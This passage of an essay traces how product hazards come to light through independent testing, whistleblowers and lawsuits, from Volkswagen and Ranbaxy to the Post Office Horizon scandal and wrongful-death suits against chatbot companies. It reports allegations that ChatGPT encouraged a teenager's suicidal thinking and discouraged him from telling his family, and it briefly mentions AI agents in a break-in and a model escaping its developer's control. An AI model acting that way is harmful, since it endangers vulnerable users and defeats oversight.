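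One investigation began in March 2005, when a 21-year-old student died after a defibrillator made by Guidant short-circuited. Guidant told Hauser and a colleague, Barry Maron, that it knew of about 25 other failures. It had corrected the design in 2002 but had not warned doctors whose patients had the older version. The two cardiologists took the story to the *New York Times*, and Guidant recalled the device within weeks of publication.

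The FDA approved the Sprint Fidelis, a thin defibrillator lead made by Medtronic, in 2004. When a lead breaks, the defibrillator may give painful shocks for no reason or fail to give one that the patient needs. In 2007 Hauser and colleagues compared the Fidelis with an older Medtronic lead in their own patients and found that the Fidelis failed significantly sooner. Dhruva and Redberg (2012), in *Medical Device Regulation*, credit independent cardiologists with recognising the problem before the FDA and the manufacturer did.

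The FDA's database already contained reports of broken Fidelis leads, but not the number of leads in use. The hospital had both numbers.

However, a single hospital can detect only large differences. Suppose it has fitted 500 leads of a type that normally fails in 1% of patients within two years. It would expect five failures, and it would see ten or more by chance about 3% of the time. It could therefore only just detect a doubling of the failure rate. A national registry like the Australian one for hips could detect much smaller differences.

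Medtronic recalled the Fidelis lead in October 2007, after doctors had implanted it in about 268,000 patients. These patients had to choose between a risky operation to remove the lead and living with one that might fail. *Recalls of Cardiac Implants in the Last Decade* (Zhang, Kriza and colleagues, 2015) lists five deaths for this recall, but Medtronic had linked the lead to 13 deaths by March 2009.

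Outsiders can also find evidence in an official database that its owners have missed. Zhang and colleagues list three deaths for the 2011 recall of the Riata, a defibrillator lead made by St. Jude Medical. In 2012, Hauser and colleagues went through individual reports in the FDA's database and attributed 22 deaths to Riata failures. St. Jude disputed the analysis and asked the journal to retract it, but the journal refused.

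### From a suspicion to a recall

The Volkswagen, rosiglitazone and Fidelis investigations went through much the same steps.

| Step | Volkswagen | Rosiglitazone | Sprint Fidelis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to look | High road emissions in Europe | Little evidence about effects on the heart | Broken leads in the hospital's patients |
| Measurement | Portable equipment | GSK's trial summaries | Hospital records |
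| Comparison | The same cars in a laboratory | Other patients in the same trials | An older lead |
| Publication | ICCT report, 2014 | Journal article, 2007 | Journal article, 2007 |
| Body that could compel a response | CARB and the EPA | FDA | FDA |

Ideally, the maker should not control the measurement. This was only partly true for rosiglitazone, because GSK had run most of the trials and written the summaries. Nissen and Wolski asked the company to give its full data to an independent academic centre, but they could not compel it to do so.

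Volkswagen went on selling the cars for 16 months after the ICCT published its report. The regulators succeeded because they could keep its new cars off the market. The ICCT could neither do that nor demand a recall. After Volkswagen's admission, the California Air Resources Board gave the company 45 business days to propose one. It then rejected the proposal for lack of detail, according to its *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*.

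### Products that recognise a test

Emissions tests are standardised and public so that independent laboratories can repeat them fairly. Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* that manufacturers therefore also know exactly what to prepare for. The main American test prescribes the car's speed at every moment for about 31 minutes, and Volkswagen's software looked for this pattern. In 2014 the company added a check for whether the steering wheel was being turned, which isn't necessary when a car is on rollers.

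The West Virginia team caught Volkswagen because it tested the cars in conditions that the software did not recognise as a test. A more accurate laboratory would not have caught the company. The California Air Resources Board (2015) later adopted the same idea, and told Volkswagen that it had found similar behaviour in an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg by using unusual driving cycles.

Contag and colleagues examined the software instead, collecting 926 versions of the engine-control program and writing a tool to search them for Volkswagen's defeat device. The tool found 406 potential matches. They also found a different device, based on a timer, in the Fiat 500X, and believed they were the first to identify it publicly. Much of their technical documentation was leaked material from websites for car enthusiasts who modify their engines, and the work would have been much harder without it.

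Regulators had known about defeat devices for decades. In 1973, the EPA accused Volkswagen of using them, and the company settled for $120,000. In 1998, the agency made similar accusations against seven makers of heavy-duty engines. Yet it still relied mainly on predictable tests for cars.

High emissions on the road don't prove that a carmaker cheated, though. ICCT (2014) compared 15 diesel cars over 97 trips, and Yacobucci notes that other makers' cars also exceeded the limits in ordinary use. At the time, only Volkswagen had been accused of using a defeat device. Some cars may have had controls that worked poorly outside the laboratory, as the BMW's did on the mountain road.

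### Pressure and money

Companies can make outside research risky for the people who do it. A US Senate committee report concluded in 2007 that executives at GSK's predecessor had complained to Buse's superiors about his warnings about rosiglitazone and threatened a lawsuit. GSK denied trying to silence Buse. Such threats may work even when the company would lose in court, because a university researcher has little to gain from a long legal fight. One possible remedy is a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue people who do research in good faith under agreed rules.

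Companies also have legitimate reasons to object. Besch, Chalagalla and Carder describe the West Virginia centre's later tests of five Fiat Chrysler diesel vehicles in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, the company complained that a law firm suing it appeared to have paid for the work, that the centre would not discuss its methods, and that the comparison between road and laboratory results was unfair. Researchers should explain their methods, particularly when their funder wants a certain answer. But an interested funder doesn't make a finding false. Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to cheat emissions tests on diesel vehicles of the same models. Auditors paid by the company they examine face the opposite suspicion, that they will find too little.

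The most common obstacle is probably that nobody pays for routine checks. Carder thought the emissions had gone unnoticed because testing was expensive and slow, and nobody was looking. Two people needed eight hours to fit the equipment to one car. The ICCT's $69,000 was tiny beside the $4.3 billion in penalties Volkswagen agreed to pay in 2017, but nobody knew that beforehand. Most checks of this kind will find nothing dramatic, so they are hard to fund individually or publish. Five years after the scandal broke, ICCT (2020) still said that regulators could not rule out undiscovered defeat devices without more data from the road.

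## Whistleblowers

The engineers who designed Volkswagen's defeat device could have told regulators about it in an afternoon. Whistleblowers can also supply proof that the maker knew about a hazard, which matters because penalties often depend on intent. And they can reveal hazards that show up only in internal records, such as a drug whose shelf life was made up.

Whistleblowers can supply proof that the maker knew about a hazard, which matters because penalties often depend on intent. They can also reveal hazards that show up only in internal records, such as pills with an invented shelf life, which look the same as any others.

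Whistleblowers can only report what someone inside already knows, so they expose concealed hazards but do very little to discover unknown ones. The distinction can be less clear in a large company, where each of many people may know only a small part of the problem until someone puts the parts together.

### From noticing to action

An employee who notices a hazard usually raises it with a manager first. If that fails, the employee may tell a regulator or a journalist, who has to check the claim before anyone with power over the company will act on it.

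Most attempts at whistleblowing probably end inside the company. Nobody can count them properly, since an employee who gives up leaves no public record. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) reports interviews with 26 people whose lawsuits had led to settlements. Of the 22 who had worked for the companies, 18 first tried to fix the problem internally. The study could not include employees who tried to fix a problem internally and then gave up.

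### Dinesh Thakur and Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy was India's largest drugmaker and sold generic medicines, cheaper copies of brand-name drugs. In 2004 the World Health Organization (WHO) inspected Vimta, a laboratory that had tested Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs, and found identical results for different patients. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) describes what happened next, based on more than 1,000 confidential company documents. Rajinder Kumar, Ranbaxy's new head of research, asked Dinesh Thakur, an engineer who managed research information, to check the data behind every drug in every market.

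Thakur gave each of his project managers a region, and they compared Ranbaxy's manufacturing data with what the company had told regulators. A preliminary report took ten days. Ranbaxy had won approval for 163 products in Brazil since 2000 but had fully and accurately tested only eight of them. Elsewhere it had invented results or submitted results from other products and countries.

Kumar presented the findings to a committee of the board on 14 October 2004, according to The Week's *Capping a scandal* (2019). The slides listed more than 200 products, across more than 40 countries, that had some fabricated data. Kumar proposed withdrawing the affected drugs, repeating the tests and telling regulators. The board did not back him, and he resigned within two days. A former company official told Eban that management had ordered the investigation because it didn't know about the misconduct. That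 may be true of some managers, but the company kept most of the findings from regulators.

Many other people had noticed problems at Ranbaxy. Kathy Spreen, a doctor in the US office, saw that blood-level data for two Ranbaxy drugs perfectly matched the data for the brand-name versions, which never happens with real data. She spent more than a year trying to get executives to follow the rules, then quit in June 2005. In 2009 a company lawyer learned that staff had carried a competitor's acne drug to India in a suitcase while Ranbaxy was supposed to be retesting its own. Executives told him to drop the matter, and he wrote a memo for the files. As far as Eban's account shows, neither went to a regulator at the time.

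After Kumar left, Thakur had no protector. Internal auditors spent ten weeks in his department, and the company accused him of viewing pornography at work. Thakur says its IT staff planted the evidence. He resigned in April 2005.

That August he wrote to regulators in the US, Britain and Brazil and to the WHO, using a false name and deliberately broken English. None replied. He then wrote to the head of the FDA, and an official there asked for a conference call.

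The FDA checked Thakur's claims by inspecting Ranbaxy's factories. It gave the company almost three months' notice, as was normal for foreign inspections. He warned that executives were already at the factories, producing documents for the inspectors. At the Paonta Sahib factory, inspectors still found that staff routinely discarded raw data and left patients' complaints uninvestigated. The chambers used to test how drugs age were full of samples that no logbook identified.

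FDA inspectors had visited the same factory 14 months earlier and found nothing wrong. The second team knew where to look, which probably explains most of the difference between the two results.

| Date | FDA or court action | Time since Thakur's first emails |
|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | Inspection of Paonta Sahib | 6 months |
| June 2006 | No new applications from that factory | 10 months |
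| February 2007 | Search of Ranbaxy's US headquarters | 18 months |
| September 2008 | Import ban on 30 products | 3 years 1 month |
| January 2012 | Court-supervised agreement on quality | 6 years 5 months |
| May 2013 | Guilty plea | 7 years 9 months |

The FDA told Eban that it had acted appropriately on the evidence it had. A regulator can't ban drugs based on an anonymous email, and a criminal case takes years to build. But the agency had approved 11 of the 30 banned products after Thakur first contacted it, and it did not recall the stock already in American pharmacies. A congressional investigator said that all eight inspectors who had gone to Paonta Sahib would refuse to take a Ranbaxy drug.

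Ranbaxy paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS-OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Prosecutors charged no executives. Thakur received $48.6 million of the settlement, as Business Standard reported. By then he had lost his job, paid for a round-the-clock guard outside his home, and spent almost two years dealing with the FDA without a lawyer.

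Nobody knows how many patients the drugs harmed. In 2003 Thakur's small son had an ear infection, and his fever lasted three days on Ranbaxy's version of an antibiotic, then went away within a day of switching to the brand-name drug. That could easily have been a coincidence. When a weak medicine fails, the patient stays ill, so doctors are likely to blame the disease. Substandard drugs are therefore hard to detect through clinicians' reports, and whistleblowers are better placed to expose them. Under the coding rule, the WHO's inspectors get credit for exposing the Vimta tests, and Thakur for exposing the wider fraud.

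### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen, a data scientist, secretly copied internal documents before she left Facebook in May 2021. She disclosed 22,000 pages, according to WBUR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's quest to make the internet safer* (2023). She gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, the Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress.

CBS News published Frances Haugen's eight SEC complaints about Facebook in *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. In Facebook's own research, 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram, which the company owned, said Instagram worsened thoughts of suicide and self-injury, and 17% said it worsened eating problems. In another internal study, staff created accounts that followed mainstream conservative pages, including Fox News and Donald Trump. Within two days, Facebook began recommending conspiracy content to those accounts.

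These claims were much easier to check than Thakur's. The documents were Facebook's own, so the argument was mostly about what they meant. Instagram replied that on 11 of 12 measures of well-being, girls who were struggling said the app made things better rather than worse. Both sides could be right, since a product can help most of its users and seriously harm some of them. The bigger problem is that the research recorded what girls believed about Instagram, without comparing them with similar girls who didn't use it. The figures therefore amount to a large set of case reports, which is enough to justify a suspicion but not to verify it.

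Another dispute came from two measures that sound alike. An internal study estimated that Facebook acted against about 2% of the hate speech on the platform. A Facebook vice president answered that the prevalence of hate speech was only 0.05%. Both figures can be low at once, because the first is the share of hate speech that Facebook acted against and the second is hate speech as a share of what users saw.

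In May 2021, months before Haugen's leak, 44 attorneys general had already urged Facebook to drop its plans for a version of Instagram for under-13s, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Nationwide Investigation into Instagram’s Impact on Young People* (2021). Haugen added proof that Facebook's own researchers had found signs of harm. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told Congress that he did not believe the platform harmed children.

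The first responses were fast. Facebook paused the children's version of Instagram in September 2021, after the newspaper stories, and a group of states opened an investigation in November. Axios' *State AGs launch Instagram investigation* (2021) described the investigation as a response to Haugen's revelations.

Larger changes took almost five years. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta, formerly Facebook (CBS News, *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion*, 2026). In August 2026 the two sides proposed a settlement under which Meta would pay $17 billion over ten years, limit under-18s to two hours a day unless a parent agreed to more, and accept an independent auditor (Ruwitch, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). The deal still needed a judge's approval, and Meta denied the states' allegations. Haugen's documents started the process,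 but they were not the only reason for its outcome. By then the states had also done their own investigation and called other insiders, including Arturo Béjar, a second whistleblower.

Haugen faced less retaliation than most whistleblowers. Facebook had not sued her when she testified to Congress in October 2021, and New Statesman reported little blowback. But protecting her cost more than she could have afforded herself. Her lawyer John Tye said in The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021) that Whistleblower Aid, the non-profit that represented her, had already spent well over $250,000 on lawyers, advisers, travel and redacting documents.

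### Retaliation and rewards

Thakur's experience is more typical. Most of the named whistleblowers in the corporate-fraud study also said they had lost their jobs or responsibilities. Half of the 26 people Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed reported stress-related health problems. The 26 received rewards of $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million. All of them had won their cases, so these figures leave out people who took the same risks and got nothing.

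Rewards seem to bring more employees forward, judging by healthcare fraud, where rewards are common. But a reward can't explain Thakur's first alert, because he didn't learn that he could qualify for one until March 2007, 19 months after his first emails.

The SEC can pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. It reported almost 25,000 tips for the 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It paid 47 people that year, or roughly one for every 230 of the remaining tips. This ratio is a poor measure of accuracy, because cases take years and a correct tip may concern a violation too small to earn a reward. It does show how much sorting a reward programme requires. Nobody seems to have followed up a fixed set of these tips to see how many proved right, as Venning did for case reports.

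Rewards might also make coworkers distrust each other. Dyck et al. knew of no sign of this in industries that already offer rewards, but thought it needed more study.

### Dangerous but lawful conduct

American law mostly protects employees who report violations of the law. No law forbade an app that made teenage girls feel worse about their bodies, so Haugen's complaint about teenagers' health accused Facebook of misleading investors and the public, as Just Security's *SEC Complaints Fallout from the Facebook Files Part 3* explains. Tye told her to file with the SEC partly because filing would give her legal protection against retaliation.

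Her protection therefore depended on what Facebook had said about Instagram. If the company had published the research, or had never commented on children's safety, her legal position would have been much weaker, even though Instagram would have been just as harmful. Rewards also don't cover harmful but lawful conduct, because they are a share of penalties.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that ordinary whistleblower protections fall short because many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. The month before, OpenAI had dropped exit agreements under which former employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company.

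### AI whistleblower law at the end of 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly closes the gap. It bars developers of the most powerful AI models, known as frontier models, from punishing a covered employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger breaks no law. The law also protects reports that the company has violated SB 53. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made a report.

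The limits are fairly tight:

- Only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are covered.
- A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a few listed routes such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.
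- Protected reports can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Journalists and outside researchers are not on the list.

A chatbot that slowly worsened eating disorders in thousands of teenagers would probably fall outside this definition, because the harm would not come from a single incident. An engineer outside the safety teams who found a danger would not be covered either, though California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to the government.

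EU law covers more people. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. They can go straight to an authority, and can go public if the authorities don't act in time or the danger is imminent. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has run an online channel for anonymous reports since November 2025.

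The directive still requires a breach, but it defines a breach to include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. That might cover some dangers the AI Act doesn't explicitly forbid. Courts have had little time to decide how broadly that definition applies.

The US has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley and co-sponsors from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former workers, including contractors, who report that AI poses a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one has broken a law. It would also stop companies from using contracts to remove those rights. The bill was still in committee at the start of 2026, and there is no sign that Congress has passed it since.

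### OpenAI's dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information was involved.

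Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator the company had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three fear that how the company communicated about the dismissals has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

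Outsiders can't tell who is right from the public evidence; they would need to see the policies and the messages. A company can have good reasons to control information about its models, even when it shares some of it with an evaluator, but it could also label a warning "sensitive information" because the warning is embarrassing.

Whatever the answer, employees who can't tell which kinds of contact with an evaluator are safe will probably avoid some that OpenAI would have allowed. SB 53 would not reassure them much, because its list of recipients does not include private evaluators such as METR.

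## Lawsuits and investigative journalism

In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over its documents, even if no whistleblower comes forward.

Most of these cases begin with an injury. The injured person or a relative finds a lawyer, who files a complaint alleging what the company did wrong. If the judge lets the claim go ahead, the lawyer can obtain company documents through pre-trial disclosure. American lawyers can also question the company's engineers under oath in depositions. Experts examine the product and the documents, and their findings may reach the public through court filings, a trial, a reporter or a letter to a regulator.

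A company may have to hand over internal records in a lawsuit even if it goes on to win. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, defendants can face "expansive discovery into design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments" well before trial. Journalists can't compel disclosure, but they can publish without waiting for a legal claim, and a published story often prompts other people with the same problem to come forward.

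### The GM ignition switch

Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in March 2010 when her 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt slid into the path of another car. The engine had cut out while she was driving a few days earlier, and her parents hired a lawyer, Lance Cooper, even though the crash looked like an ordinary accident on a wet road. The car's data recorder showed that the ignition had moved out of the "run" position seconds before the crash.

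The Cobalt's ignition key turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it from "run" to "accessory", which stopped the engine, cut power assistance to the steering and brakes, and disabled the airbags.

Cooper asked Mark Hood, an engineer in Florida, to find out why. Hood bought a replacement switch from a dealer for about $30 and compared it with the one from Melton's car. The two had the same part number, but in the new switch the small plunger that holds the key in place was longer and its spring was stronger, so the key took more force to turn. Somebody had improved the switch without changing its number, so nothing in GM's parts records suggested that the switches were different. GM's investigators had been puzzled for years because later Cobalts didn't seem to have the problem.

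In April 2013 Cooper showed the difference to Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for the switch, who denied under oath that he knew of any change. Documents from the supplier, Delphi, later showed that he had approved it in April 2006. GM settled with the Meltons in September 2013 for $5 million, on confidential terms. The following February GM announced a recall of about 780,000 cars. Cooper wrote to the regulator that the recall left out other models with the same switch, and GM extended it within a week. By the end of March the recall covered 2.6 million cars.

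The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had held much of the evidence for years. In 2005 GM had warned dealers about the stalling. In 2007 Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, investigated a crash that had killed two teenagers, found that the ignition had been in the "accessory" position, and linked this to the airbags' failure to inflate. His report reached NHTSA and GM. That year, an NHTSA official proposed an investigation of Cobalt airbags, citing 29 complaints and four fatal crashes, but a review panel saw no clear trend. NHTSA again decided against an investigation in 2010. Some of its staff believed that airbags stayed powered for a while after the ignition was off, so they saw the stalling and the airbag failures as separate problems.

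GM had made a similar mistake. According to Anton Valukas, a former prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, the company's engineers treated the stalling as a matter of customer convenience because drivers could still steer. A *New York Times* reviewer had reported in June 2005 that his test car stalled on a freeway while his wife was driving. GM responded to such stories by saying that drivers could take things off their key rings.

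Under the coding rule, Young gets credit for the first alert about the airbags. He counts as an outside researcher, although an unusual one, because he worked for neither GM nor NHTSA. His report lacked a physical explanation and proof that the part had changed, and the Melton case supplied both six years later. It's hard to see how anyone would have got them without a lawyer who could pay an engineer and question DeGiorgio.

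GM at first acknowledged 13 deaths. A compensation fund run by another lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg, eventually accepted 124 death claims. That number isn't a scientific estimate. Feinberg's fairly generous standard of proof would have raised it, but families who never suspected the switch wouldn't have applied, which would have lowered it.

### The Post Office Horizon system

Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu and its subsidiary ICL built for the British Post Office, is probably the closest precedent for a hazard in widely used software. The Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches. If Horizon showed that a branch had less cash than it should, the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer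 was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all of that evidence.

The subpostmasters were the first to notice the problem. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Llandudno in Wales, reported an unexplained shortfall of about £6,000 in 2000. He refused to pay, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Lee Castleton, in Yorkshire, rang the helpline 91 times. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000 and won, which left him owing £321,000 for its legal costs. Many subpostmasters later recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having trouble.

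A lawsuit could have exposed the problem as early as 2004. The Post Office and Julie Wolstenholme, a subpostmistress in Lancashire, had to appoint a joint expert, Jason Coyne, in their dispute. He reviewed about 90 of her support calls and concluded that system failures had without doubt caused 63 of them. The Post Office settled with her confidentially and kept prosecuting other people based on Horizon's figures.

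Bates contacted the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* the same year, but one man's account was not enough to publish. After Castleton also got in touch, the reporter Rebecca Thomson looked for more cases, and in May 2009 the magazine printed the stories of seven subpostmasters. The Post Office denied that Horizon was at fault, and the national press barely followed up. But other subpostmasters read the article and realised they were not alone. Within months, Bates and others formed a campaign group, the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance.

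Members of Parliament took up the complaints, and in 2012 the Post Office hired a firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, to look into them. The firm's interim report in 2013 disclosed that software defects had affected 76 branches. The Post Office ended the firm's work in 2015. That year Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, told the BBC that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied.

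None of this forced the Post Office to concede. In 2016 the campaigners sued, eventually with 555 claimants and money from a firm that funds lawsuits for a share of the proceeds. The most valuable evidence was Fujitsu's Known Error Log, an internal database of faults and workarounds. The Post Office's lawyers at first questioned whether it existed and called it irrelevant. They then had to hand over thousands of entries, and thousands more turned up after the trial ended. Coyne, now working for the claimants, used these records to trace individual bugs.

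One of the bugs came to light in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. A subpostmistress transferred £8,000 to a smaller branch. The screen failed to clear, so she kept pressing Enter. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so the accounts showed £24,000 in cash that did not exist. Fujitsu found that the same fault had affected 88 branches over five years.

The judge, Peter Fraser, ruled in December 2019 that the original version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust", and that its successor still had a significant number of bugs in its early years. He likened the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat", and found that faults in the software had produced false shortfalls on numerous occasions and that Fujitsu could change a branch's transactions without the subpostmaster knowing.

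By then the two sides had settled for £57.75 million. About £46 million went to legal costs and the funder's share, leaving roughly £21,000 for each claimant. The larger benefit came from the findings. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and in 2024, after a television drama about Bates, Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute. A public inquiry has estimated that around 1,000 people were convicted.

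The order of events was important. The claimants found each other partly because of the *Computer Weekly* article. A single subpostmaster could not have paid for the case, as Castleton's bill shows, and a funder is unlikely to have backed one. Roll, a former employee, could describe remote access from memory, but the error log was much harder to dismiss. Users raised the first alert, and it took another 19 years to get a court's finding, mainly because the Post Office answered each complaint as if it were the only one.

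### Delay and secrecy

Injury lawsuits start only after someone is hurt, and they are usually slow. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Must Stand Trial on Addiction Claims* (2025) reported that lawyers had spent years on the evidence before the first of thousands of cases against social media companies could go to a jury.

Even then, much of the evidence may stay hidden. TikTok and Snap, two of the four defendants in the first of those trials, settled on undisclosed terms in January 2026, just before it began, according to the Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026). A family that has lost a child can have excellent reasons to accept such an offer, but the company is often paying partly for silence, and people still using the product get nothing from the deal. GM settled confidentially with the Meltons five months before the first recall.

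Judges also issue protective orders, which forbid the lawyers to share documents obtained through disclosure. Some orders protect medical records or real trade secrets. In 2019 Reuters examined 115 of the largest groups of American product-liability cases from the previous 20 years and found that judges had sealed evidence about public health or safety in about half of them. A settlement can instead make evidence public, as when New York made GSK publish the trial results that later caused alarm about rosiglitazone.

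### Silicone breast implants

Lawyers need to persuade a jury, which is different from establishing a cause. During the 1980s doctors published case reports of women with silicone gel implants who had developed connective-tissue diseases such as lupus, scleroderma and rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the body's own joints, skin or organs. In 1984 a San Francisco jury awarded Maria Stern about $1.7 million against the manufacturer, Dow Corning. Her lawyers had found company documents in which employees worried about silicone leaking from the implants, but a later settlement sealed those documents. In December 1991 another jury awarded Mariann Hopkins $7.3 million.

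The FDA restricted the implants in 1992, saying the makers had not shown them to be safe. Many people took the restriction as confirmation that the implants caused disease. By 1994 the makers had agreed to a settlement of more than $4 billion, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy the next year. More than 400,000 women registered claims.

At least a million American women had implants, and connective-tissue diseases affect roughly 1% of women, so about 10,000 women would have had both by coincidence. The case reports and lawsuits could not show whether the real number was higher.

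The first good comparison appeared in June 1994, after the big verdicts. Sherine Gabriel and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic found connective-tissue disease in 5 of 749 women with breast implants and in 10 of 1,498 similar women without them, which is 0.67% in both groups. The study was small, and its 95% confidence interval ran from about a third of the risk without implants to almost three times that risk. A pooled analysis of many studies in 2000 narrowed the interval to between 0.62 and 1.04 times the risk without implants. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine had also found no convincing evidence of a link. Some later studies have reported modest increases in particular diseases, so implants could still have a small effect on a rare disease, but the evidence doesn't support the claims made to the juries.

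The lawsuits did show that Dow Corning had tested its product poorly, and implants do rupture and harden. Clinicians later discovered that textured implants can cause a rare lymphoma, which the litigation had not covered. I suspect that company documents made the disease claims seem stronger than they were. A memo from a worried engineer is good evidence that the company had doubts, but it isn't evidence of how often women with implants fall ill. The ignition switch and Horizon were easier cases because an expert could measure the switch on a bench and trace a Horizon bug through a log.

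### Lawsuits over chatbot deaths

The coincidence problem is larger in the wrongful-death suits against chatbot companies. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide, so among a billion users we would expect roughly 90,000 such deaths a year even if chatbots had no effect. Unlike the implant cases, however, these cases have transcripts as evidence, which show exactly what the chatbot wrote to the person and when.

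In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that its chatbot had drawn him into a harmful relationship and contributed to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including wrongful death, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy, so the judge did not find that the chatbot had caused any harm.

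Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer, will probably never go to trial, because Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle it in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases, and ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. The public learned what some of Setzer's conversations contained because Garcia's lawyers quoted them in the complaint, but the company's own records of how its chatbots had responded to other teenagers were never examined at trial.

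Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They had found his ChatGPT conversations by searching his devices. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking, discussed methods with him and discouraged him from letting his family see how bad things were. According to Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nobody intervened.

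The lawyers filed that last allegation before any disclosure by OpenAI, so they may have got the numbers by running Adam's messages through the company's moderation tool themselves. If so, the figures show what OpenAI could have detected. Disclosure could establish whether its systems raised these flags at the time and whether anyone saw them.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. Both sides' descriptions of the transcripts could be accurate, since thousands of messages can contain many referrals to a helpline and some terrible replies. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint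 quoted the chats selectively and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. By December 2025 the family wanted only a selected portion kept sealed. Without the full text, outsiders can't judge which account is more representative.

The suit had some effect before any court ruled on the facts. After it was filed, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents when a teenager may be in distress, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

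The Raine case is now part of a coordinated proceeding, which a San Francisco judge ordered early in 2026 for a group of similar suits. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 suits and reported that they were on hold until a trial judge was assigned, while the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reported that the lawyers were still filing new suits in October 2026 and expected them to join. Coordination lets the claimants share disclosure, much as the 555 subpostmasters did. That disclosure might reveal how often OpenAI's systems detected users at risk and what the company did about them, which no single family's transcripts can show. It could not settle whether ChatGPT raises the risk of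 suicide, because that would require a comparison group.

### California's suit against OpenAI

States can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. The suits mainly allege that the company made false claims about safety, particularly children's safety. Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa's suit includes a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

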